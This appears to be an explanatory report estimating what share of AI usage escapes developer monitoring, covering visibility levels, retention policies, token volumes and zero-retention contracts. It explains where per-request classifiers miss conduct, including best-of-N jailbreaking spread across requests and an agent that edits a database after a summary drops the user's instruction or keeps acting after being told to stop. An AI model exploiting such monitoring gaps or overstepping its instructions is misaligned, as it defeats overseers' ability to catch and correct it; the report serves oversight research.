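# Estimating what fraction of real AI usage escapes developer monitoring

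## What a developer can see, and what counts as unseen

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train AI models and let people use them through apps, through paid APIs, or by releasing the models for download. They also monitor part of that use. Software scans prompts and responses for misuse, such as attempts to write malware, and for models doing things nobody asked them to do. Employees read some of what the software flags. A good deal of use escapes this monitoring. For example, a bank may have a contract under which the developer keeps none of its data, or a hobbyist may run a downloaded model on an offline laptop. No one publishes how much use escapes, so any figure has to be an estimate based on numbers companies have reported, calculations from those numbers and, where neither is available, assumptions.

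An estimate needs a definition of "unseen", because people use the word for different situations. The developer of a model is the organisation that trained it, not a company that hosts it, resells it or builds a product on it. Developer monitoring means any check of prompts (the text that goes into a model) or outputs (the text that comes out) by the developer's staff or by software the developer runs. A filter that a hospital puts on its own chatbot does not count, however good it is, because what it catches may never reach the developer, who could retrain the model.

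### The path of a request

When a person types a question into OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini, the app sends it to the developer's servers, along with the conversation so far and some standing instructions. Software there splits the text into tokens, the units a model reads and writes, each roughly three quarters of an English word. The model then produces its answer one token at a time. Running a trained model this way is called inference.

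The developer can check this exchange at three points. A classifier, a program trained to sort text into categories such as "harmless" and "possible weapons request", can score the prompt before the model answers and the output as it appears. Because the app saves the conversation so that the person can return to it, the developer can also run more software over the saved copy days later, along with the account's other activity. OpenAI lists classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching (comparing a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files) among its automated methods, and its team may review what these methods flag.

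An API (application programming interface) lets other companies' software send requests directly to the model. A travel firm might use one to put a booking assistant on its website. The developer's servers handle the traveller's question much as they would in the chat app, and the same classifiers can run before and after inference. Unlike the chat app, though, the API leaves the developer with no chat history to keep for the traveller, so it holds a copy afterwards only if it logs traffic to catch abuse or if the travel firm uses a feature that needs storage, such as file uploads. Because its customer is the travel firm, the developer also may not know who the traveller is or what the website did with the answer.

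Some requests never reach the developer. A model's weights are the numbers that training has set, often hundreds of billions of them, and anyone who has them can run the model with suitable hardware and some free software. A model whose weights the developer has published is called an open-weight model. Whoever downloads the weights runs the model themselves, so the developer has no requests to check.

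The app, the API and the downloaded copy are channels, or ways people reach a model. The channel does not fully determine how much the developer can see, because one API can serve customers on very different terms.

### Four levels of visibility

A request's visibility to the developer depends on whether the developer's software checks it, whether that software can return to it later, and whether a person at the developer can read it. Four combinations of these conditions cover nearly all real use.

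| Level | Does developer software check the content? | Can the software return to it later? | Can the developer's staff read it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | No | No |
| B | Yes, one request at a time | No | No |
| C | Yes | Yes | No |
| D | Yes | Yes | Yes, if flagged |

Real contracts can be hard to assign to one level, mostly because they make exceptions for flagged material. Anthropic's *API and data retention* allows the company to keep flagged prompts and outputs for up to two years, even if the customer's contract otherwise rules out storage. OpenAI keeps any image its scanner flags as possible child sexual abuse material so that a person can review it, whatever the customer's settings. A workable rule is to classify requests by what happens to them if they aren't flagged. If the developer checks every request but keeps only the few that are flagged, that is level B, because nobody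 can go back to the rest.

The fractions of all usage at each level are *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, which add up to 1. The strict unseen share is *a*, the usage whose content no developer system checks. The broad unseen share is *a* + *b*, which adds the usage that software checks once and then discards. The strict share suits questions such as how much usage a developer could not block even if it knew exactly what to look for. The broad share is a better guide to how much usage nobody can re-examine after a new kind of failure is discovered.

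Level C belongs in neither, so *c* should be reported as its own number. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* distinguishes a promise that employees cannot see the data from a promise that the company's systems cannot, since any software that scans a conversation has to read it. This distinction is easy to miss in company announcements. In that sense, level C is far from level A, but it also falls short of level D. Private Safety Processing, a design that OpenAI previewed in August 2026, scans stored content for patterns and sends the company only a risk category and severity. A customer who wants to dispute an alert can choose to share the text. Such software can find what its makers thought to look for, but people usually discover unforeseen failures by reading a transcript and noticing something odd, which nobody at the developer may do at level C.

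The levels describe what a developer could examine, not how much of its stored traffic it does examine. A chat at level D may get at most a routine scan before it is deleted from the server.

### What a one-request check misses

Level B can still count as unseen in some sense, even though a classifier has scored every word, because some conduct looks innocent in each request and suspicious only across many requests.

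A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. In best-of-N jailbreaking, a simple example of misuse, the attacker sends hundreds of slight variations on one forbidden request, hoping that one gets through. Suppose each variation has a 0.5% chance of working. A single try will almost certainly fail, but the chance that at least one of 500 succeeds is 1 − 0.995^500, or about 92%. The 0.5% is invented for illustration, and treating the tries as independent overstates the attacker's chances, but repeated tries do make success much more likely. A classifier that scores each request separately has 500 chances to make a mistake, and the attacker needs only one mistake. Anyone holding a month of logs would find 500 near-copies of the same forbidden question from one account, a pattern that is hard to mistake for anything else. Anthropic's *Data retention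 practices for Covered Models* gives this attack as a reason for storing 30 days of traffic to its most capable models, along with espionage and data-extortion campaigns that spread their work over many requests.

The evidence that an agent has gone wrong can also be spread across several requests. An agent is a model that carries out a long task by taking actions such as editing files or running programs. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) mentions a system that keeps acting after its user has told it to stop. A check that reads one request at a time can sometimes catch this, because models keep no memory between requests and the software around them usually resends the history, which may include the instruction to stop. But long tasks outgrow the amount of text a model can take in. The software then trims old material, replaces it with a summary, or splits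 the job among several agents with separate histories. For example, a user might tell a coding agent in the morning to leave the customer database alone. By the afternoon, a summary has dropped that instruction, and the agent edits the database. The later request contains only an ordinary database edit, so a reviewer would need to see both requests to tell that the agent overstepped.

A developer at Level B can discard the text and still keep a count of the flags an account has raised. OpenAI says its existing safety systems already return a signal about the type of activity they detect. Counting flags catches an attacker who trips the classifier 499 times, but it misses the database edit because that never raised a flag.

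It is harder to say how much real misconduct falls into this gap. Both companies say that some serious risks show up only across requests, but neither page gives a number for cases caught that way. Anthropic's decision to require storage for its strongest models from June 2026 is better evidence of these risks than either company's statements, because many business customers want no storage and the requirement cost Anthropic some sales.

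### Where ordinary terms fall

The large consumer apps are at level D. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, the company saves ordinary conversations until the user deletes them, then removes them within 30 days, with exceptions for security and legal duties. It may also keep "temporary" chats, which never appear in the user's history, for up to 30 days for safety purposes. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* describes a similar policy for Claude, except that Anthropic can keep conversations flagged as breaking its usage policy for two years and the classifier's scores for seven years.

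Google goes further in its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, under which human reviewers read a subset of chats to improve the service as well as to enforce its rules. Google keeps the chats they have read for up to three years and deletes the rest after 18 months unless the user picks another period. If a user turns off the setting that saves activity, Google keeps chats for only 72 hours, though it still uses them, with help from reviewers, to protect its users and the public. That user remains at level D, but only just, because a scheme that unfolds over two weeks would outlast the retention window, the period for which the developer stores content before deleting it. The four levels don't account for the window's length, which is a weakness.

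The apps are the easy part of the estimate. Their users cannot negotiate terms, so one published policy determines how much the developer can see of many millions of people's usage.

API terms vary more. OpenAI logs API traffic by default and keeps the logs, which may include prompts and responses, for up to 30 days. Google does the same for 55 days on the Gemini API, its service for independent programmers. Google's *Abuse monitoring* allows authorised employees to assess what the filters flag. Both are level D.

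Yet the same Gemini models drop a level when a company uses them through Google Cloud, which runs classifiers over the traffic and may log prompts only if something looks suspicious. Customers with a negotiated master agreement are exempt even from this logging by default. Abuse investigators have no record of an unflagged request, so this is level B. (For one model with loosened restrictions on hacking tasks, Google may log everything for up to 30 days, and for master-agreement customers no human may read the logs, which makes it a level C case.) Zero data retention (ZDR) contracts, under which the provider does not keep prompts or outputs after processing them, are also level B if the developer's classifiers still run, as they do at OpenAI.

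Anthropic's ordinary API terms are hard to classify because two of its pages describe them differently. *How long do you store my organization’s data?* says Anthropic deletes API inputs and outputs within 30 days, which suggests it stores them for about a month. Its API documentation says conversation content is "not retained by default", with an exception for the most capable models. Both can be true, since deleting something at once also deletes it within 30 days. But if Anthropic stored nothing by default, customers would have little reason to negotiate a ZDR contract. The console where customers choose their settings also labels 30-day retention as "standard", and when Anthropic imposed 30-day storage for its strongest models, it told customers without ZDR that nothing would change for them. The sentence in the documentation therefore probably refers to what individual features store,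 and ordinary Claude API traffic probably sits at level D.

That placement is an assumption. If, hypothetically, Anthropic's ordinary API traffic made up 10% of all usage, moving it from level D to level B would raise the broad unseen share by ten percentage points and leave the strict share unchanged. The broad share is generally more sensitive to such assumptions, because it can depend on how one reads a sentence in a help page.

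### Use that employers cannot see

Help Net Security's *Most enterprise AI use is invisible to security teams* reports a finding by Lanai that organisations' own IT and security staff do not know about 89% of the AI use inside them. The main problem with using this figure here is that it measures what employers miss, which may differ from what AI developers miss. The article also gives no sample size or method, and Lanai has a commercial interest in the result because it sells software for detecting AI use on employees' devices.

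The developer can see much of that use. In one of the article's examples, finance teams preparing for a stock-market listing moved sensitive information into personal ChatGPT accounts without their employer's knowledge. OpenAI had those conversations on its servers, under consumer terms, at level D. Other examples involve AI features inside products the employer had approved, such as Salesforce. What the developer can see in those cases depends on its contract with the product's maker, and the 89% figure doesn't reflect the terms of those contracts.

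An employer can also see AI use that the developer can't. A law firm that installs an open-weight model on its own servers and logs every prompt can see all of its staff's AI use, so it would add nothing to Lanai's figure. But all of that use is at level A and counts toward the strict unseen share.

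## Choosing the unit and the total

The unseen share is a fraction of usage, which can be counted in people, conversations, requests, tokens, money or chip time spent running models. The choice of unit can change the answer several-fold. For example, Doubao, the chat app of the Chinese company ByteDance, accounts for far more usage when counted by users than by revenue. In the first half of 2026, it had more than 200 million daily users but earned less than a million yuan a day, mostly from shopping commissions, according to figures from the outlet LatePost in iFeng Tech's *豆包大模型的日均tokens调用量达到180万亿* (2026). That is less than a tenth of a US cent per user per day.

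Counting tokens instead of users can give much more weight to people who run agents. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in June 2026 that the heaviest token user at the company uses 100 billion tokens a month (Axios, *Sam Altman dishes on OpenAI's top token user*, 2026). He put the world average at about 100,000 a month per person (The American Bazaar, 2026), so a token count gives that user the same weight as a million average people.

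### What each unit overweights

Counting users gives the same weight to someone who asks for a recipe once a week and an engineer who runs agents all day, so it overstates free apps' share of usage. It also counts people more than once if they use ChatGPT at home, Gemini on their phone and something else at work.

Counting conversations shows how often people come back, but a conversation can be one question or a day's work. Much API traffic, such as a program that sorts invoices overnight, has no conversations at all. Counting requests includes that program but gives it too much weight, because it may send a million tiny ones. Request counts also overstate agent use, since a single instruction can set off several calls to the model, as TechNode's *China's daily AI token calls reach 140 trillion* (2026) points out.

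Tokens measure how much material a model handles, which is roughly how much a monitor would have to read. But an agent usually rereads its whole history at every step, so token totals count the same material many times. If an agent makes 50 calls and each adds 2,000 tokens to the history, the finished record is 100,000 tokens long, but the model has processed 2.55 million. Video also inflates the count. An analyst in Global Times' *China's daily AI token use surges to 140 trillion* (2026) says that making a short drama with AI can take far more tokens than drafting an article. The same article equates 100,000 monthly memberships of QwenWork, Alibaba's office tool, with about 2 trillion tokens. That is about 20 million tokens per member, 200 times Altman's world average.

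Measuring usage by revenue overweights expensive models. More seriously for this estimate, it gives almost no weight to unchecked usage of downloaded models, because people who run a model on their own computer usually pay the developer nothing. A strict unseen share measured in revenue would therefore be low even if such usage were common.

Computing time covers unpaid use, but it overweights large models and depends on how efficiently engineers run them. Yicai's *我国日均词元调用量已突破500万亿* (2026) describes Mooncake, a system that uses separate groups of chips to process prompts and generate answers, whereas older systems use the same chips for both. Mooncake serves 75% more requests on the same hardware, so a company that switched to it would need about 43% less chip time to serve the same requests.

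Tokens are the best main unit, mostly because companies publish token counts and because those counts include unpaid use. Estimates should also report the number of users, since some failures have little to do with the volume of text. A chatbot can encourage one person's delusion in a few thousand tokens, while a coding agent may process millions without incident.

### The weighted sum

With a unit chosen, the unseen share is a weighted average over channels:

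U = Σ wᵢ × uᵢ

Here wᵢ is channel i's share of all usage, so the weights add up to 1, and uᵢ is the unseen fraction of that channel's usage. Strict values of uᵢ give the strict share, and broad values give the broad share.

This example uses invented numbers for three channels. A free chat app has 90 million users, who each use 20,000 tokens a day. An API serves 8 million people, mostly through agents, at 900,000 tokens each per day. Another 2 million people run downloaded models at 500,000 tokens each per day. The developer stores all app traffic, so the app's uᵢ is 0. ZDR contracts cover 40% of API traffic, so the API's broad uᵢ is 0.4. The downloaded models have a uᵢ of 1. The app brings in 30% of revenue and the API 70%.

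| Unit | App (u = 0) | API (u = 0.4) | Downloaded (u = 1) | Broad unseen share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 90% | 8% | 2% | 5.2% |
| Revenue | 30% | 70% | 0% | 28% |
| Tokens | 18% | 72% | 10% | 38.8% |

The monitoring is the same in every row, but changing the weights alone moves the estimate from about one-twentieth to more than a third.

The table also uses the same uᵢ in every row, a simplification that a real estimate shouldn't make. If only large customers negotiate ZDR, contracts that cover 40% of the API's tokens might cover just 5% of the people who use it. The share by users would then be 2.4% instead of 5.2%. wᵢ and uᵢ have to be in the same unit, and it is easy to mix units by accident, for example by multiplying a channel's share of revenue by the fraction of its customers who have a ZDR contract.

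### What the companies report

Google publishes the longest series of token volumes, which contains two different counts. The first covers both its consumer products and its sales to developers. In Alphabet's *2025 Q3 Earnings Call* (2025), Google's parent company reported more than 1.3 quadrillion tokens a month "across all our surfaces". The second covers only customers' direct use of Google's own models through its APIs. This count was more than 16 billion tokens a minute in Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026), about 22 billion in July according to Pichai (2026) in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, and nearly 32 billion by 28 October according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Alphabet Google Ad Revenue Up 10.5%* (2026). The October figure is equivalent to about 46 trillion tokens a day, about twice the rate of two quarters earlier.

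Both counts are available for May 2026. PC Gamer's *AI Mode has been a revelation, our biggest upgrade to Search ever* gives 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month for all Google products, or about 107 trillion a day. An Alphabet investor presentation gives about 19 billion a minute for the APIs, or 27 trillion a day. The APIs made up about a quarter of the total, and the rest came from Google's own products, presumably including the AI answers in its search engine. AI Mode, the conversational version of Google Search, has more than a billion monthly users, according to The Decoder's *Gemini's next leap depends on building "much larger base models"* (2026). Whether search summaries count as "AI usage" depends on the definition, since many people get them without asking. Excluding them would shrink the total and raise the share of every unseen channel.

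OpenAI's best-known figure, 6 billion tokens a minute in October 2025, covers only its API. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Bests Google in Race for Consumer AI Token Consumption* reports this figure and compares it with Google's 1.3 quadrillion tokens a month. The comparison is uneven because Google's figure includes its consumer products, while OpenAI's excludes ChatGPT, which had more than 800 million weekly users at the time. A later figure of 15 billion tokens a minute, or about 22 trillion a day, comes from a personal blog by Ifrah, so it deserves less trust.

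CnTechPost's *ByteDance daily token usage tops 100 trillion as AI race heats up* (2026) gives an indirect clue to OpenAI's full volume. It describes ByteDance's cloud arm, Volcano Engine, as the third company in the world to reach 100 trillion tokens a day. Google is very likely one of the first two. If OpenAI is the other, its API accounts for less than a quarter of its tokens, and ChatGPT probably accounts for most of the rest.

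American cloud providers disclose less. Yang's *How China overtook the US in AI token usage* puts Microsoft's 2025 volume at 500 trillion tokens, an average of 1.4 trillion a day. The investor Tunguz notes that Microsoft expected more than 250 customers to pass a trillion tokens each in a year, which implies at least 250 trillion and is consistent with Yang's figure. Both figures are too old to use for late 2026 without a large correction. Amazon (2026) reported in October that token volume on Bedrock, its service for running AI models, had grown nearly 17-fold in a year, but we can't calculate a total from that growth rate without a starting volume.

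ByteDance reported that its Doubao models processed 120 trillion tokens a day in March 2026, double the figure from three months earlier (TechNode, *Doubao surpasses 120 trillion daily tokens as usage doubles in three months*, 2026). By June the figure was 180 trillion (Securities Times, *两年增长1500倍，豆包大模型，最新发布*, 2026). The head of Volcano Engine credits AI video and agents for much of the growth, so a good part of the total isn't people chatting.

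The available figure for Alibaba is a market share. World Journal's *AI推理需求爆發 中企搶建Token工廠 火山引擎市占奪冠* (2026) cites the research firm IDC, which counted 1,944 trillion tokens on Chinese public clouds in 2025 and gave Alibaba Cloud 28% of them. That is about 1.5 trillion a day, probably far below Alibaba's real volume. IDC gave ByteDance 49.5%, or 2.6 trillion a day, while ByteDance's own count was approaching 60 trillion a day. Either most of ByteDance's tokens come from its own apps and internal work, which a count of cloud sales would miss, or the two counts use different rules. Either explanation could also apply to Alibaba.

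China's national figures are the largest and least certain. The National Data Administration put daily use at 100 billion tokens in early 2024, 100 trillion at the end of 2025 and more than 140 trillion in March 2026. Zhang (2026) adds in *China's AI token usage jumps over 1,000-fold in two years* that no independent data were available to check these figures. Xinhua's *China reports roughly 21.1 quadrillion token calls in 2025* (2026) gives the agency's total for that year. IDC's public-cloud count covers about 9% of it.

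Two official Chinese estimates of daily token use in June 2026 differ by a factor of almost three. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology put it at about 500 trillion, according to Global Times' *China's token prices double, usage triples amid AI application boom* (2026). CCID, a research institute under the industry ministry, put it at more than 175 trillion, according to IT Home's *工信部赛迪研究院：我国人工智能推理数据量首超训练数据量* (2026). The higher figure is easier to believe because ByteDance alone reported 180 trillion that month. The two bodies may be counting different things. In November, the head of the National Data Administration still listed standards for measuring and billing tokens among the agency's next tasks, according to Yicai's *国家数据局：积极拓展词元服务应用场景* (2026).

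| Whose tokens | Period | Trillion a day | Status | What the number covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, all products | May 2026 | 107 | Derived from a monthly figure | Consumer products and APIs |
| Google, APIs | October 2026 | 46 | Derived from a per-minute figure | Google's own models only |
| OpenAI, API | Undated | 22 | Derived from a second-hand figure | Leaves out ChatGPT |
| Microsoft | 2025 | 1.4 | Derived from a second-hand annual figure | Probably its cloud's model service |
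| Amazon Bedrock | Third quarter 2026 | Unknown | Only growth reported | Includes OpenAI and Anthropic models |
| ByteDance | June 2026 | 180 | Reported | Doubao models, including video |
| Alibaba Cloud | 2025 | 1.5 | Derived from a market share | Public-cloud sales only |
| China | June 2026 | 175 or 500 | Reported | Unclear; should include ByteDance and Alibaba |

The companies announce these volumes as single numbers, without specifying how much, if any, is cached input or reasoning tokens. Cached input is text that the server has recently processed and stored in partly computed form, so that reading it again takes less computation. In the example of the agent that makes 50 calls, nearly all of the 2.55 million tokens could be cached input. A company that counts cached input would report about 25 times as much usage as one that doesn't, for the same work. Reasoning tokens are the working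 that many models write before they answer. Users often don't see this text, though it can be much longer than the answer.

### Counting the same token twice

When a bank uses Anthropic's Claude through Bedrock, Amazon counts the tokens in Bedrock's volume, and Anthropic may count them in its own. Suppose a developer reports 20 trillion tokens a day, 5 trillion of which go through a cloud provider. The cloud provider reports 8 trillion, which includes those 5 trillion plus 3 trillion from other developers' models. The two reports add up to 28 trillion, but customers used only 23 trillion, because both reports count the same 5 trillion.

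Double counting also distorts the weights. The cloud carries 8 of the 23 trillion, or 35%, but dividing by the double-counted total of 28 trillion gives 29%. If the developer sees a smaller share of its cloud traffic than of its direct traffic, this error makes the estimated unseen share too low.

The remedy is to count each token once, under the channel the customer used to reach the model. Google's API count helps because it covers only Google's own models, not any others that Google Cloud sells. ByteDance's 180 trillion tokens should already be included in China's total, so adding the two figures would count those tokens twice. Marketplaces such as OpenRouter can also cause double counting because they forward requests to other companies' servers. OpenRouter handled 252 trillion tokens in the last week of November 2026, according to etnet's *中國AI大模型周調用量環比增近50%，DeepSeek單款模型達100萬億Token創新高*.

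### Turning revenue into tokens

Sometimes the only figure for a channel is its revenue. Dividing that by the average price per token gives a token volume, and the average price depends on the mix:

average price = (share of new input × its price) + (share of cached input × its price) + (share of output × its price)

*OpenAI API pricing in 2026* (Adi, 2026) gives OpenAI's list prices on 8 September 2026 as $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Astra, and $2 and $12 for the smaller GPT-5.6 Terra. If we assume that 80% of tokens are new input and 20% are output, the average price per million tokens is $18 for Astra and $4 for Terra.

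Suppose a developer with these prices earns $70 million a day from its own API and $30 million through a cloud. If everyone uses Astra, the cloud's share of tokens equals its share of revenue, 30%. If the cloud's customers all use Terra instead, their $30 million buys 7.5 trillion tokens, while the API customers' $70 million buys 3.9 trillion, so the cloud's share of tokens is 66%.

Discounts have a similar effect. Adi lists output from GPT-5.6 Sol at $20 at the standard rate and $10 on Batch, a service for work that can wait. If the cloud's customers used Astra at half price, their 30% of revenue would correspond to 46% of tokens.

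Caching can distort the result even more. Securities Times reports that ByteDance charges 6 yuan per million input tokens for Doubao 2.1 Pro, 30 for output and 1.2 for cached input. A chatbot with 80% new input and 20% output would cost an average of 10.8 yuan per million tokens. An agent with 80% cached input, 15% new input and 5% output would cost 3.36 yuan, so each yuan of revenue from the agent represents about three times as many tokens as a yuan from the chatbot.

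Prices also vary by country and over time. In the academy's October report, the average Chinese price nearly doubled from the second half of 2025 to 2026, but typical new models abroad still cost 8.7 times as much. On Amazon's Bedrock, spending by Fortune 500 companies grew nearly sevenfold while total tokens grew nearly 17-fold. This is only weak evidence that the average price fell, because the two figures cover different customers.

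An estimate of Anthropic's token volume shows the uncertainty. OhmyNews' *미국 '초고가 두뇌' vs. 중국 '초저가 인프라', 승자는 누구?* (2026) starts from annualised revenue of $47 billion in May 2026, about 80% of it from the API. The article converts the API revenue, $103 million a day, to between 10 and 20 trillion tokens, which implies a price of $5 to $10 per million. At the $18 average for Astra, the same revenue would correspond to fewer than 6 trillion tokens a day.

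The method doesn't work for flat-fee subscriptions, where heavy and light users pay the same, or for apps like Doubao that earn their money from something else.

### A rough total for mid-2026

The low total is 319 trillion tokens a day, made up of 107 trillion for Google, 22 trillion for OpenAI's API, 10 trillion for Anthropic and 180 trillion for China, which can hardly use less than ByteDance alone reports. The high total is 727 trillion, with the same figure for Google but an assumed 100 trillion for OpenAI including ChatGPT, 20 trillion for Anthropic and 500 trillion for China.

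Both totals exclude Microsoft and Amazon to avoid counting OpenAI's and Anthropic's tokens twice, so they miss some other models that those clouds sell. They also miss most models that people outside China run on their own machines. Altman's world average would give a much smaller total, about 27 trillion tokens a day for 8.2 billion people. Google alone reported four times that, so his remark was probably imprecise.

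An unseen channel of 30 trillion tokens a day would be 9% of the low total and 4% of the high one, even if the channel's size were known exactly. Most of the difference between the totals comes from China, which accounts for 56% of the low total and 69% of the high one. A worldwide share measured in tokens may therefore depend more on how much of their own traffic ByteDance and other Chinese developers can see than on the terms of any American contract.

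## Estimating the share under zero-retention contracts

Usage under a zero data retention (ZDR) contract is normally at level B, so it adds to the broad unseen share but not to the strict one. How much it adds depends on who can get such a contract and how many of those customers want one.

### What the contract covers

OpenAI grants ZDR only to API customers who apply and are approved. They must accept extra conditions and make sure their own users follow OpenAI's rules. They can choose between two settings. Modified Abuse Monitoring keeps prompts and responses out of the logs OpenAI uses to catch misuse, but features that need storage can still save text. The ZDR setting also keeps prompts and responses out of those logs, and it overrides any request to save a response.

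Some features store text even for ZDR customers. These include uploaded files, saved conversations, fine-tuning (further training on a customer's own examples) and the half-price Batch service. ChatGPT's Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans don't qualify for ZDR, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*.

At Anthropic, ZDR can cover API workspaces, the coding tool Claude Code for enterprise customers, and Claude bought through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud. It doesn't cover consumer plans, or the chat app and the office assistant Cowork when a company gets them through its Claude enterprise plan. A law firm's document-search software might therefore be at level B while the lawyers' chats in the Claude app are at level D.

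OpenAI still keeps account details, billing records and usage statistics for ZDR customers. It apparently also keeps classifier results, since the contract excludes only the customer's content from the logs. The exception for images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material exists because US law requires OpenAI to report such material.

After written notice, OpenAI can also replace ZDR with one of two substitutes for a particular customer's use of a particular model. Under Safety Retention, OpenAI may store and read what its classifiers flag, while unflagged traffic stays at level B. Under Private Retention, OpenAI stores content in encrypted logs that its software can scan but its staff can't read unless the law requires it. This is level C, though perhaps not for every request. OpenAI's terms for one of its services allow it to retain flagged content and "a sample of requests", which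 suggests that it discards some of the rest.

### What the companies publish

OpenAI and Anthropic must know how many tokens run under ZDR, because they bill for them. Neither is known to have published the number.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October before selling shares to the public, would be an obvious place to look for the share of traffic under ZDR. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that page 49 discusses trouble over data retention for Fable, one of Anthropic's most capable models. He counts this among several reasons why revenue grew by "only" 45% in the third quarter, along with customers' dislike of other recent Claude models and strong competition from OpenAI. Retention is therefore a business problem of some size, but his account doesn't give the share of traffic under ZDR. In a passage Axios quotes from its August 2026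 risk report, Anthropic predicts that mandatory storage will be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention", but the passage doesn't estimate how many customers that is.

A guide for life-sciences companies by the consultancy IntuitionLabs describes OpenAI's ordinary monitoring as a default "that most customers never leave". It gives no figure, and customer counts would be a poor guide to token volume anyway. The best evidence of demand for ZDR is what happened when Anthropic took it away.

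### The dispute over Fable 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic began requiring 30 days of data retention for all use of two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Both use the same underlying model. Fable is on general sale with extra safeguards against hacking and biological misuse, while Mythos is available only to approved partners. The rule applied on every platform, including cloud platforms. In *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*, Forrester warned that the rule overrode zero-retention agreements companies had already negotiated.

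Customers could keep zero data retention for older models, but only in a workspace without access to the new ones, so a company that wanted both needed separate workspaces. If it instead turned on storage in its existing workspace, Anthropic would presumably store its traffic to older models there too.

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* cites stolen login details as a reason for the rule that matters to the customers themselves, in addition to jailbreaks and espionage spread over many requests. If a thief uses a bank's account to write malware, the requests appear to Anthropic to come from the bank. The only sign of the theft may be a change from the bank's usual behaviour, and a developer that discards everything has little to compare it with.

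The customers' objections were partly legal. Many work under rules about who may see privileged legal documents, drug-safety reports or non-public financial information, and Anthropic's reviewers could read flagged material. Adding another company that holds sensitive data also means notifying clients and rewriting contracts. And anything a developer stores can be stolen or end up in court. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* describes how a judge in The New York Times' copyright suit ordered OpenAI in 2025 to preserve chat logs it would normally have deleted. OpenAI said ZDR customers were unaffected because it had never had their data.

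Some organisations refused to use Fable 5. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models on secret reasoning puzzles, declined to run its verified tests on the model because Anthropic would have had a copy of the questions.

OpenAI saw an opportunity and, on 19 August, reaffirmed that it would offer ZDR for its most capable models. It also previewed Private Safety Processing, a monitoring system designed to work alongside ZDR. Anthropic announced its own system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, on 1 September. Until that was ready, it let eligible customers use Fable with ZDR for their own internal applications. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* called this a reversal, which is accurate for the temporary exemption. The permanent system still requires 30 days of storage but lets the customer store the data.

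Anthropic had described its rule as essential for catching sophisticated attacks, but it backed down in less than three months. It probably wouldn't have done so for customers who brought in negligible revenue. More than 100 companies helped design the replacement, including every US bank that regulators class as important to the global financial system, and Anthropic says it talked with a quarter of the Fortune 100. But those companies took part because they cared about retention, so their participation doesn't show how common that concern is. Anthropic may also have been more worried about losing future sales than about its existing ZDR traffic.

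### Monitoring data that the customer holds

Both new systems try to detect patterns across many requests without letting the developer's staff read the requests. Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a customer can opt in to any or all of three features: storage in its own cloud account, encryption keys it manages, and review by software alone.

1. An employee's request goes to Claude, and Anthropic's real-time classifiers check it as usual.
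2. The prompt and the answer go into the bank's own cloud storage, encrypted with the bank's key, and stay there for 30 days.
3. Anthropic's detection software scans the stored material from time to time. It compares requests across sessions and accounts, looking for stolen credentials or attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons.
4. If the software finds something, the bank gets an alert with details of the conversations involved and decides what to do. Anthropic gets an alert too, but can't open the text.

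Metz, who reported on the early rollout in November, writes in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that the cloud provider runs the detection software. The system therefore doesn't fit neatly under a definition of developer monitoring that requires the developer to run the software. It still fits best at level C, because Anthropic writes the software, decides what it detects and learns when it finds something. A bank that took the storage but declined software-only review would presumably stay at level D, since Anthropic's staff could still review flagged conversations.

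OpenAI's Private Safety Processing, also level C, works in much the same way. After the usual check of each request, the content goes to storage the customer controls. Another option, still under development in August, stores it on OpenAI's servers under a key that only the customer has. If the scan finds something, the customer receives the full alert, and OpenAI receives the category and severity, which it can use to decide whether to act against the account.

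OpenAI and Anthropic treat customers who don't want the new system differently. OpenAI still offers plain ZDR, so these customers can stay at level B unless OpenAI withdraws ZDR for the model they use. Anthropic describes its ZDR exemption for Fable as temporary. Once the exemption ends, customers who turn down Enterprise Frontier Safeguards will have to accept ordinary storage, at level D, or use a less capable model.

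| Arrangement | Where the text is afterwards | What the developer's staff can read | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZDR | Nowhere, unless flagged | Little or nothing | B |
| OpenAI's Safety Retention | OpenAI's servers, if flagged | Flagged text | B |
| OpenAI's Private Retention | OpenAI's servers, encrypted | Nothing, unless the law requires it | C |
| ZDR with Private Safety Processing | The customer's storage | Alert category and severity | C |
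| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, all options | The customer's cloud account, for 30 days | An alert without the text | C |
| Anthropic's rule of June 2026 | Anthropic's or the cloud's servers, for 30 days | Flagged text | D |

The detection software has to decrypt the text, so the promise that the developer's staff can't read it depends on controlling what else can access the decrypted text. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, the engineer who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, discusses two techniques for this. Confidential computing runs a program in a protected part of a chip's memory that even the machine's operator can't read. Remote attestation lets the chip prove which program it is running, so a customer could check the program before releasing its decryption key. Tetali lists software updates among the unsolved difficulties, probably because a detector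 for a newly discovered attack is a new program that customers would have to decide whether to trust.

Outsiders have had little chance to check either system. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* found in August that neither company had published an independent audit or the criteria its software uses to judge conduct unsafe. It was also unclear whether someone suing the developer could obtain logs held by a customer. OpenAI has since produced a technical white paper, which its API documentation cites. For Anthropic, Metz reports "occasional 15-minute scans", but it is unclear how often they run and whether each scan lasts 15 minutes or covers 15 minutes of traffic. A system that scans only a small part of the stored traffic is closer to level B in practice.

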